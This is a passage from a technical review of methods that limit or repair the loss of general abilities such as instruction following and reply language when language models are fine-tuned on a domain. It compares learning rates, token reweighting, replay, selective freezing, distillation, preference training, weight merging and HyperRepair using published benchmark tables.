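| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.8 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 26.6 | 67.3 |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower in the domain and 31 points higher on general ability than those trained at the higher rate. Qwen2.5-3B had the largest domain loss, at 5.1 points.

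Their theoretical argument treats the model as a compressor. A model's total loss on a text is also the length of the code that a compressor using the model's probabilities would need for it, so damage shows up as longer codes for general text. Let Δ be the improvement the developer wants on domain text and λ the size of each training step. Under their assumptions:

rise in code length on general text ≤ k₁ × Δ + k₂ × Δ² × λ

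The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. For the same domain improvement, smaller steps lower the upper bound on the damage. But the first term doesn't contain λ, so the bound allows some damage even with tiny steps, and it allows more when the model has more to learn. Actual damage could be far below the bound, even at a high learning rate.

In a companion result, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of tokens per training answer to which the parent gives a low probability. Worked reasoning with 100 such tokens would require steps a fifth as large as a label with four. This fits the ESCI experiments, where models that trained on bare labels tolerated the higher learning rate. It fits less well with the short-answer models of Shi and colleagues, which lost most of their instruction following. The theorem accounts for the number of low-probability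 tokens but not for models learning to stop early.

A lower learning rate isn't always safer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that short training runs lowered the IFEval score of the raw model Qwen3-14B-Base from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and to 40.5% at 1 × 10⁻⁵. The run at the lower rate also learned less, scoring 28.7% on AIME 2024 against 44.3% for the other run. Perhaps it had lost some of the model's old behavior before fully learning the new behavior, although a second epoch raised its IFEval score by only about a point. Both rates are at least ten times the lower rate Lin and colleagues used, so these results don't directly contradict theirs.

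The loss in domain performance can also be larger than it was on MedCalc. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* compares Qwen3-4B's replies head-to-head before and after training on Galician. After ordinary SFT, the trained model won 89.0% of the comparisons, adjusted for ties, but lost 25.1 points on IFEval. A small learning rate reduced the IFEval loss to 0.1 points but also lowered the win rate to 77.5%. For a second model, the win rate fell much less, from 97.0% to 94.0%, while the IFEval loss shrank from 16.7 points to 4.1.

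### Giving some tokens less weight

If surprising tokens do much of the damage, a developer can reduce their influence without slowing down everything else. Lin and colleagues do this with token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR). They choose weights w that add up to 1 and minimise:

sum over tokens of (w × loss) + τ × sum over tokens of (w × log w)

The first part favours easy tokens. The second stops the weight from piling up on a few of them, with τ controlling how strongly. The solution makes each weight proportional to exp(−loss/τ), which equals p^(1/τ), where p is the token's probability. In practice, TALR uses p^(1/τ) directly and sets τ at every step to the median of the answers' average losses in that batch. To keep any token from dropping out, it also has a minimum weight, which *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets at 0.01.

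Take the pump company's answer "lithium grease", whose average loss was 1.073, and suppose τ has the same value:

| Token | Probability | Ordinary push on its score | TALR weight | Push with TALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lithium" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| "grease" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| end of reply | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The push towards the new fact shrinks to about an eighth of its size, and the strongest push is towards ending the reply, as it is when each token is weighted by its probability. The weight on "lithium" recovers as the model learns that token, so TALR postpones learning hard tokens more than it excludes them.

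On MedCalc, Lin and colleagues compared TALR against an L2 penalty on moving the weights away from the parent's values, and against FLOW, which reduces the influence of whole examples that are hard for the parent. The scores are averages over the same three models.

| | Domain, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Domain, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
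| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Lowering the learning rate preserved more general ability than switching to TALR did. At the higher rate, TALR kept 12 points more general ability than ordinary SFT and lost 1.7 points of domain accuracy, which is a good tradeoff. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate kept another 19 points of general ability and lost less than one further point of domain accuracy.

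TALR has done worse in other researchers' experiments. When Diao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics, ordinary SFT raised its average mathematics score from 68.3 to 69.4, while TALR lowered it to 64.4 and caused slightly more forgetting. In the Galician experiment, TALR had the same win rate as a small learning rate but a somewhat larger IFEval loss. These results may understate what TALR can do, because researchers often put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own, but it can't be counted on to work without some adjustment.

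Diao and colleagues call their entropy weighting entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT):

EAFT loss = −(sum over tokens of H̃ × log p), with H̃ = (entropy of the 20 likeliest tokens) / log 20

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) compares EAFT's weight with TALR's and with a simpler method that uses p itself. If two training tokens both have a probability of 0.01, TALR gives them the same weight. EAFT's weight also depends on the model's other predictions. It is 1 where the 20 most likely tokens are equally probable, and about 0.04 where the model gave a different token a probability of 98%. The model can therefore still learn a fact for which it had no strong prediction. Calculating the entropy from only 20 tokens takes almost no extra computation, and the result has a correlation of 0.999 with the entropy over the whole vocabulary.

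Besides the large mathematics gains already described for Qwen2.5-32B, Diao and colleagues report three experiments on models with 4 billion parameters:

| | Parent | SFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: domain score | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics: IFEval | 81.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Medicine: domain score | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Medicine: IFEval | 85.0 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| Tool use: domain score | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
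| Tool use: IFEval | 81.0 | 77.8 | 78.6 |

In medicine, EAFT avoided about two thirds of the IFEval loss without reducing the gain, but in tool use it avoided a quarter of the loss and gave up two thirds of the gain. It's hard to say how much these models learned from either method, because the gains were only about a point. EAFT also makes models harder to correct by design, and Diao and colleagues don't recommend it for replacing outdated or mistaken beliefs.

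### Replay and the languages in the data

Reweighting can't help with abilities that the training data never exercises. Replay adds examples that do exercise them, so the training loss rises if the model forgets those abilities. In the Thinking Machines experiment, for example, including 30% chat data avoided most of the drop in IFEval score.

*Finetune Once* (2025) points out that the right proportion of general data tends to differ between domains, and that the computation needed to find it grows quickly as more mixes are tried. Trying every mix from one to N parts of general data per part of domain data means processing N(N + 3)/2 times as much text as the domain set contains. For the pump company's 5,000 examples and N = 5, that is 100,000 examples per epoch.

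The content of the data matters too. Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, took models that already followed English instructions and trained them on instructions in 11 other languages from MultiAlpaca, a multilingual relative of the English collection Alpaca. Some of the models had learned to follow English instructions from Alpaca, so both phases of training taught similar tasks. Others were finished assistants released by Mistral and Meta.

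| IFEval, English | Before the multilingual phase | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, similar data (Alpaca) | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| Mistral-7B, dissimilar data (released assistant) | 55.0 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, similar data (Alpaca) | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, dissimilar data (released assistant) | 73.5 | 18.2 |

Aggarwal and colleagues measured similarity with a program that turns sentences in any language into comparable lists of numbers, and compared the average list for each dataset. MultiAlpaca's similarity was 0.92 out of 1 to Alpaca and 0.75 to the Mistral assistant's replies. The researchers conclude that dissimilar instructions cause the loss of English.

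The parents in this comparison also differ in quality. The released assistants followed instructions much better than the Alpaca models, so their performance could decline more, and the Mistral assistant still beat the Alpaca version after the damage. A pump company that starts from a good modern assistant is in the same position. It has never seen the parent's training set, so it can't make its own data resemble that set, but it can use the parent to generate some of the answers.

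Aggarwal and colleagues tried generative replay among other remedies. The parent model answered English instructions from Alpaca, and they added these answers to the multilingual data. For English replay, they used the same kind of instructions with Alpaca's own answers. They also tried freezing, which leaves some layers unchanged during training. The multilingual score averages results on question answering, exam questions and summarisation.

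| | Mistral: IFEval | Mistral: multilingual | Llama: IFEval | Llama: multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released assistant | 55.0 | 26.2 | 73.5 | 40.5 |
| Multilingual phase, no protection | 46.2 | 30.2 | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| English replay, 10% | 59.3 | 27.6 | 42.0 | 35.9 |
| Generative replay, 5% | 54.0 | 29.8 | 26.9 | 34.8 |
| Generative replay, 10% | 56.7 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 20.4 |
| Ten layers frozen | 36.4 | 26.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
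| LoRA | 38.3 | 32.1 | 19.6 | 7.5 |

In Mistral, a little replay prevented all or nearly all of the IFEval loss and lowered the multilingual score by at most 2.8 points. In Llama, more than half of the loss remained even with the best remedy. Another method is to freeze the ten layers that changed most when the raw model was trained into an assistant. This doubled Llama's IFEval score after the second phase but lowered Mistral's by ten points.

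The Llama figures are somewhat suspect. The released assistant scored 34.0% on MMLU, while the version with English replay scored 60.3%. A small amount of Alpaca data can hardly have caused such a large gain, so something probably went wrong when the researchers tested the released assistant.

They also recommend training in two phases rather than mixing all the languages from the start. Their averages support this for the other languages but not for English, where mixing did equally well with Mistral and better with Llama (33.5 against 26.5).

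If a company needs its model to reply in German, the obvious step is to include German prompts in the replay data. English chats alone would help preserve instruction following, but no term in the loss would cover German replies. The parent model can write the German answers, which avoids machine translation and a style unfamiliar to the model.

### Changing fewer weights

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. Later results don't all agree. Shi and colleagues found less forgetting with LoRA, while Liu and Niehues found about as much as with full fine-tuning. In the Galician experiment, LoRA learned as much as ordinary SFT, with a win rate of 90.5%, but lost 45.6 points on IFEval, compared with 25.1 for SFT. On MMLU, LoRA lost only 2.1 points, compared with 10.4 for SFT, so a developer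 who checked only exam questions would have thought LoRA was much safer.

The learning rate probably explains some of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues ran all the methods at the same two rates, although LoRA normally needs a much higher one. LoRA reached 18.1% on MedCalc at the lower rate and 26.6% at the higher. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 1 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 1 × 10⁻⁶ or less for full fine-tuning in its reinforcement learning runs. Gemma3-4B's general score with LoRA was also 12.41% at both of Lin and colleagues' rates, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a measurement of forgetting.

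Source-Shielded Updates (SSU) choose the protected weights by looking at what the parent already does. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, give the procedure:

1. Run the parent on 500 general instruction examples and record how strong each input to each weight matrix is.
2. Score every weight as its absolute value times the strength of its input.
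3. Add up the scores in each column of the matrix. A column holds all the weights that multiply one input.
4. Freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals, and train the rest on the new text.

They applied this to assistant versions of OLMo 2, training on 200 million tokens of documents in each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA, and half fine-tuning (HFT) freezes randomly chosen whole matrices that make up about half of the weights. The translation score, chrF++, is based on the short sequences of letters and words that a translation shares with a reference.

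| Average over five languages | 7B: IFEval | 7B: translation from English | 13B: IFEval | 13B: translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 67.5 | 20.1 | 76.3 | 22.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.6 | 30.7 | 44.8 | 33.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 66.9 | 19.9 | 71.9 | 23.0 |
| HFT | 62.1 | 29.8 | 63.1 | 33.7 |
| SSU | 66.9 | 31.0 | 73.0 | 34.1 |

AdaLoRA preserved instruction following but hardly improved translation into the new languages. SSU preserved instruction following at least as well and learned as much as full fine-tuning, which is an unusually good combination. Experiments on Igbo, all with half of the weights frozen, help explain this result. IFEval was 67.0% when the researchers froze the highest-scoring columns, 56.4% when they froze random columns and 45.7% when they froze the highest-scoring individual weights. So it matters which weights are frozen, and the weights in a column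 seem to work as a unit.

SSU doesn't need the parent model's original training data, since 500 examples from Alpaca worked as well. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest freezing 60% or more of the columns for a developer who cares most about keeping the old abilities, and less than 40% for one who cares most about the new language.

The 7B models mixed languages in 1.0% of their replies to English requests after SSU and 6.4% after HFT. One HFT model's reply to a question about looking after a wooden table included "clean ya na a soft duster", which is half Igbo. Nobody has tried SSU on the reverse problem of protecting German during English training, but a developer could include German among the 500 examples.

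In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) protect whole layers with LayRA, which applies LoRA only to the first ten layers and the last two. They chose these layers based on evidence that a model's early layers process text in its own language, the middle layers work in something close to English, and the last ones turn the result back into the user's language. They added Galician, Swahili and Urdu to the raw Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. The table gives accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

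| XNLI | Parent | Full training | LoRA | LayRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, after training on Swahili | 39.2 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 45.3 |
| Urdu, after training on Urdu | 36.4 | 39.7 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Spanish, after training on Urdu | 51.3 | 34.9 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| English, after training on Urdu | 54.9 | 49.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Owodunni and Kumar say LayRA forgets considerably less than LoRA. In these rows its advantage is about one point, and it scores about two points lower than LoRA in the new language. Both methods still lost a lot of Spanish. The main tests only compare the model's probabilities for different answers, so they can't detect whether it writes worse Spanish or replies in Urdu. This is a serious gap because LayRA trains the last layers, where Nie and colleagues found that the choice of language goes wrong.

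Deletion Tuning, from Lu and colleagues, is the most restrictive method because it can only keep a weight or set it to zero. Each weight in one matrix per layer gets a trainable number, G. During training, the model multiplies the weight by a smooth function of G between 0 and 1, which gradually sharpens into a step. At the end, weights with a positive G keep their old value and the others become zero. In the main reinforcement learning runs, training zeroed fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights.

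Surprisingly, this is enough to learn from. SFT done this way on the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark, raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 12.6% to 22.3%, compared with 21.2% for full fine-tuning. The smaller 1B model did worse than with full fine-tuning on a set of reasoning tasks, scoring 5.7% compared with 8.4%.

Lu and colleagues measured forgetting only under reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Models trained with Deletion Tuning scored within one point of the parent model on six older tests, including IFEval, while fully fine-tuned models scored 1.3 to 3.1 points lower. Training a similar number of randomly chosen weights caused more forgetting, so changing few weights doesn't explain the result. Reinforcement learning usually causes little forgetting, so the pump company would need the same measurements after SFT.

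### Answers closer to the model's own

On-policy text does less damage because it contains fewer surprising tokens, but the parent model can't supply facts it hasn't learned. One solution is to give the parent the correct answer and have it rephrase the fact.

RAFT builds on this idea. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, first have the parent rewrite each training answer. If the rewrite is close enough in meaning to the original, another model merges the two, and a panel of judge models picks the best of several merged versions. Then they train on two losses at once:

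total loss = SFT loss + λ × distillation loss

The SFT loss uses the merged answers. For the distillation loss, the model being trained writes its own reply, and the parent, which has the merged answer in its prompt, gives probabilities for each next token. This loss is the KL divergence from the parent's probabilities to the model's. λ is adjusted automatically during training to keep the two parts about equal.

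Li and colleagues tested this on three small assistants in five domains, with about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs per domain. MS-Bench is a set of open questions, and judge models grade the answers.

| Average over models and domains | Domain accuracy | MS-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 9.8 | 55.5 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| Rewritten answers only | 15.0 | 43.3 | 42.6 |
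| On-policy distillation only | 14.6 | 47.1 | 42.8 |
| RAFT | 18.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 |

Li and colleagues report that RAFT improves on SFT by 23.2% in domain accuracy and 10.2% on IFEval. These are relative figures, equal to 3.4 and 2.9 percentage points in the table. RAFT is one of the few methods here that increase the domain gain rather than reduce it. Part of this improvement comes from the merged answers. In three domains, SmolLM3-3B scored 0.9 to 1.7 points higher after ordinary SFT on the merged answers than after SFT on the original ones, and its IFEval score was the same or better. With the full method, it scored 5.0 to 6.6 points higher than after SFT on the original answers.

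The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The business scores are all consistent with a test of 81 questions, on which an improvement from 14.8% to 17.3% would be two more correct answers. Most of the IFEval benefit comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose score rose from 24.9% after SFT to 31.4%, while the other two models gained 1.7 and 0.5 points. SmolLM3 scored 31.2% before fine-tuning in this study but 71% in Shi and colleagues' study, so the two teams must have prompted or scored it very differently.

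A simpler form of self-distillation drops the merging and the judges. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues introduced it in 2026 as self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a name that an older method of rewriting answers also uses. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the model writes a reply y to a prompt x, and the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model that also sees a reference answer d:

loss = sum over positions j of KL( teacher's probabilities given d, x and y so far ‖ model's probabilities given x and y so far )

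If the mechanic's German question is in the training set, the model starts a German sentence, and the teacher, given "lithium grease", raises the probability of "Lithiumfett" at the right point. Training pushes the model towards English only if the reference answer leads the teacher to switch. With this method and full fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 41.2% to 68.0% on a tool-use test and from 32.4% to 71.2% on chemistry questions. They don't report how these runs affected IFEval scores or other existing abilities.

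### What each method needs

| Method | Needed besides the domain data | Extra computation | How researchers tested old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Nothing | Little, though learning may take longer | IFEval, mathematics, programming |
| TALR | Nothing | Almost none | The same |
| EAFT | Nothing | Almost none | IFEval, exam questions, a Chinese language test |
| Replay | General prompts with answers, ideally the parent's | More text per epoch, plus a search for the mix | IFEval, exam questions, summaries |
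| SSU | About 500 general examples | One scoring pass | IFEval, chat, safety, language mixing |
| LayRA | Nothing | Less than full fine-tuning | Accuracy in other languages |
| Deletion Tuning | Nothing | More memory than LoRA, less than full fine-tuning | IFEval and five other tests, under reinforcement learning only |
| RAFT | The parent as teacher, a merging model and judges | Sampling during training, plus the rewriting | IFEval, open questions |
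| SDFT | A copy of the model as teacher | Sampling during training | Not in Lu and colleagues' runs |

A developer can combine a lower learning rate, replay and SSU because they act on different parts of the training, but none of these studies measured whether their benefits add up. The pump company could try a lower learning rate immediately and add German replay once the parent has written the answers.

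The last column contains almost nothing about writing quality. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured language mixing, and the Galician study compared whole replies, but only in the language of the training data. None of these experiments had native readers judge the languages that training was supposed to leave unchanged. A method could therefore do well on every test in the table and still produce a model that makes grammatical errors such as "den Lithiumfett".

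## Restoring the lost abilities after training

If the pump company has already trained its model, it can still repair the model because it has the parent, which writes good German and follows instructions. Most repairs use the parent in some way. They differ in whether they change the fine-tuned weights again and in how much extra computation each reply needs.

### The parent as a teacher

In on-policy distillation, the fine-tuned model writes replies and the parent grades every token. Each round of training has four steps:

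1. The fine-tuned model writes replies to general prompts. Thinking Machines used 64 prompts per round and four replies to each.
2. The parent reads each reply and computes the probability it would have given to each token. It writes nothing itself, so this step is cheap.
3. A program compares the two models' probabilities and gives each token a penalty.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely.

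penalty = log(fine-tuned model's probability) − log(parent's probability)

Averaged over the fine-tuned model's own replies, this penalty is KL(fine-tuned ‖ parent). People call it the reverse KL because the model in training comes first. Suppose again that the fine-tuned model answers the mechanic in German half the time and the parent does so 99% of the time. An English reply gets a penalty of log(0.5/0.01) = 3.91, and a German reply gets log(0.5/0.99) = −0.68. The average is 1.61, the larger of the two KL figures calculated earlier. Training pushes the model strongly away from English replies until it agrees with the parent, at which point the penalty is zero.

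Thinking Machines applied this to the Qwen3-8B model it had trained on 70% company documents and 30% chat. The prompts came from the Tulu 3 collection and were unrelated to the company.

| | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 18% | 85% |
| After training on the mix | 36% | 79% |
| After on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval. The five-point gain in knowledge is odd, because no prompt contained a company fact. The model may have become better at recalling facts it had already learned, or its answers may have been better formed.

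This was a fairly easy case, though, and Thinking Machines doesn't report repairing the far more damaged model it trained on documents alone.

The choice of prompts matters a lot, because the student also relearns the parent's old mistakes. Distillation makes the student resemble the teacher, whether or not the teacher is better. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had become better at mathematics through reinforcement learning and distilled it towards its own earlier version. Its score fell almost exactly to where it had been before. Distilling it towards a larger teacher that scored slightly higher than the student lowered its score to the same level.

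If the parent graded answers about bearings, the pump company's model would probably unlearn what it had learned about lithium grease. The company would have to use German prompts about other subjects and hope that the repair carries over to German questions about pumps, which nobody has tested.

One way around this is to put the correct answer in the teacher's prompt, as RAFT and SDFT do. That can backfire with thinking models, which write long reasoning before they answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) trained five such models, using a copy of each model as its teacher and putting the full solution in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse at competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

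| Qwen3-1.7B, average of three competitions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 37.2% |
| Larger teacher without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger teacher with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of itself with the solution | 30.8% |

A teacher that has the solution in its prompt gives low probability to words like "wait" and "maybe", so training penalises the student for using them. After training, the students checked and corrected their own work less often. This did harm mainly when they could write more than 30,000 tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as before or better. A pump assistant that answers in one sentence is probably safe, but one that reasons at length about a fault may not be.

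Long replies cause problems even when the prompt doesn't include the solution. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's grades become less reliable towards the end of a long reply.

### Training against the wrong language

If the only problem is the language of the reply, a narrower kind of training may be enough. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt. One is in the right language and the other is in the wrong one or mixes the two:

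ORPO loss = SFT loss on the preferred reply + β × log(1 + odds of the rejected reply / odds of the preferred reply)

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the model's typical probability per token for that reply. Ordinary SFT has only the first term, which rewards Korean without directly penalising English.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, tested ORPO on two small assistants with about 10,000 Korean prompts and β = 0.1. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The table gives the share of OLMo2-7B's replies that were almost entirely in Korean. DPO, an older method, learns only from the comparison between the two replies.

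| Temperature | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2% | 99.7% | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.0% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 96.8% | 52.1% | 96.8% |

ORPO worked very well, but plain SFT on the same Korean answers worked equally well. This doesn't support Lee and colleagues' argument that models mix languages because ordinary training never penalises it. Their better evidence is that the ORPO model assigned mixed-language text a much higher loss than the SFT model did, but this made no difference to what it wrote. Neither method significantly harmed performance on a Korean multiple-choice test.

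*TLPO* found a real cost to SFT on a broader set of tests. Its own method, token-level policy optimisation, trains only at the point where a reply goes wrong:

1. The model writes a reply, and a program finds the first token in the wrong language.
2. The program takes the 16 tokens the model considered most likely at that point and lets the model continue briefly from each.
3. Training lowers the probability of the candidates that lead into the wrong language and raises the others, in proportion to how likely they already were.

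The rest of the reply does not affect the update. The figures below are averages over four assistants, each trained separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. "Clean" replies contain no words in the wrong language.

| | Clean replies, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean replies, English counted as wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
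| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

TLPO's 99.2% with almost no loss of accuracy is the best result in the table, but that test allows English words, so it misses the failure the mechanic complained about. When English counts as an error, TLPO raises the share of clean replies by 14 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points. It still does better than the other methods, though more than a fifth of its replies fail.

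The pump company would face two more problems with this method. The program detects a wrong language by its characters, so it would miss English in a German reply. The method also needs some candidates in the right language. If all 16 were English, they would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. That could easily happen with a model as badly affected as the nutrition models. Both studies started from ordinary assistants, so neither tested a model damaged by training on a domain.

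### Merging the weights

Merging needs no training at all. In its simplest form, a program takes each weight from the parent and the corresponding weight from the fine-tuned model and averages them:

merged weight = (1 − α) × parent's weight + α × fine-tuned weight

α sets how much of the fine-tuned model to keep. A model with only two weights illustrates why this can work. Its error is (w₁ − 0.6)² on pump questions and (w₂ − 0.5)² on instructions. Fine-tuning moved w₁ to 0.6, the best value for pump questions, but also moved w₂ away from 0.5, the best value for instructions.

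| | w₁ | w₂ | Error on pumps | Error on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average (α = 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The averaged model keeps 75% of the improvement on pumps and undoes 75% of the damage to instruction following. Both figures exceed 50% because a squared error grows slowly near its lowest point. Real losses aren't simple squares, and models on the path between two real models can be much worse than either, so a developer has to test the averaged model.

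Another version never trains the assistant on the domain. As *IKnow* (2025) recounts, Fleshman and Van Durme proposed in 2024 to train the raw model instead, and then to add the difference between the assistant and the raw model:

new model = raw model trained on the domain + (assistant − raw model)

Suppose the raw model has weights (0.1, 0.1) and the assistant has (0.2, 0.5), so the difference is (0.1, 0.4). If training on the pump manuals moves the raw model to (0.5, 0.2), adding the difference gives (0.6, 0.6). The resulting model has no error on pumps and an error of 0.01 on instructions. To use this method, a developer needs both the raw model and the assistant.

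Both ideas predate their use in repairing language models. In their review of earlier work, Tang and colleagues, the HyperRepair team, report that researchers interpolated the weights of image models in 2022 and were adding and subtracting weight differences by 2023. The survey *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging to recover general skills as common in practice but less systematically studied.

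Recent results are encouraging, but the best α differs between them. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) merged a clinical version of Llama with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The medical score was highest when the assistant supplied about 40 to 60% of the weights. The IFEval score rose with the assistant's share and then levelled off. Up to a point, then, a larger share improved both scores, perhaps because medical tests also require answers in the expected form. Training the clinical model on 409,593 instructions instead took more than 18 hours on one large GPU.

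*Soro* (2026), which describes two models for Tajik, found that the best mix contained only about 20% of the original assistant, Gemma 3. A developer can't copy the mixing proportion α from someone else's model, but trying ten values takes only ten test runs. The final score should come from questions that weren't used to choose α.

*Thomson* (2026) challenges the usual advice to train gently. It describes training an assistant model on documents, using LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter schedules to protect its abilities. After further assistant training, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped the documents, either in the domain or in general. Merging with the earlier model restored the lost abilities, and when the document training had been strong enough, the merged model was better both in the domain and in general. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who plans to merge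 should train harder than one who doesn't. It may not hold for the pump company, which has question-and-answer pairs and no large assistant-training stage to follow.

### Generating a repair with HyperRepair

Merged weights affect every reply, including replies about pumps that were already right. HyperRepair leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and attaches a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size. The side network reads the model's internal states and computes a correction to the last one before the choice of the next token:

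repaired state = original state + λ × correction

The gate λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the target domain, where the fine-tuned model's answers should stay unchanged.

Training a side network for every damaged model would take time, so a second network, the hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. Tang and colleagues first trained side networks for nine fine-tuned versions of the same raw model. For each version, they recorded a fingerprint, the average change in the internal states on 150 general prompts. The hypernetwork learned to turn a fingerprint into a side network. For a new model from the same family, the repair takes less than a minute on one GPU and needs no examples from the new domain.

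HyperRepair was tested on versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA on subjects absent from the hypernetwork's own training. On 15 general tests, the damaged models averaged about 82% of the raw models' score before repair and 93.4% after it, so HyperRepair recovered roughly 60% of the loss. The repaired models also kept 99.5% of their score in the domain they were trained on.

Some of the improvement probably isn't recovery. One repaired Qwen model averaged 66.7, while the raw model had scored 63.3 before any fine-tuning. The extra points can't be restored ability, and they may come from the side networks' training, which used practice questions mostly from the same 15 tests. With side networks tailored to each model, the full method gained about 7 points on the Qwen models. A single side network shared by all of them scored only 2.2 points lower, so most of the benefit didn't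 depend on what had gone wrong in a particular model.

HyperRepair's tests start from raw models and don't include IFEval or check the reply's language. The gate would also be a problem for the mechanic. His question is about pumps, so λ should be close to 0, and the model would answer in English as before.

### Letting the parent write the final reply

The mechanic needs the fine-tuned model's facts and the parent's German in the same reply. Tang and colleagues, who compared 19 models with their parents, try to combine the two with SFT-as-context, a method that runs both models. The fine-tuned model answers first. A program then gives the parent the original question, that answer, and an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks a requirement. In the pump example, the parent would receive "Lithium grease" and write a German sentence that also gives the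 reason.

The researchers measure success by a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (combined score − worse model's score) / (better model's score − worse model's score)

Across the 19 pairs, the method kept 92.0% of what fine-tuning had gained and recovered 94.2% of what it had lost.

| | Parent | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics models: correct answers, AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
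| Mathematics models: IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Mathematics models: correct and all requirements met, MathIF | 21.1% | 15.1% | 30.7% |
| Nutrition models: error on non-English meals | 85.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| Nutrition models: reply in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

The third row is the most useful because it counts only replies that a user with both needs could accept. The combination scores higher than either model alone, and higher than the 27.2% that a perfect router would reach. Such a router, a hypothetical program that always picks the better of the two models' replies, still fails when neither reply is good enough.

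A second attempt at the question does not explain the improvement. When the nutrition parent models were given their own first answers instead, their error on English meals stayed at about 36, compared with 18.4 for the combination. Averaging the two models' probabilities token by token also failed. In small samples, only 11 to 36% of replies were in the user's language, because the fine-tuned models gave such high probability to the English word "contributes".

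The drawback is having to run two models. For mathematics and programming, the second reply was at most 13% as long as the first, but only because the fine-tuned models write thousands of tokens of reasoning. For meals in English, the second reply was about twice as long as the first. The pump company's short answers are closer to the meal results. Its server must also hold both models, and the mechanic has to wait for the first model to finish.

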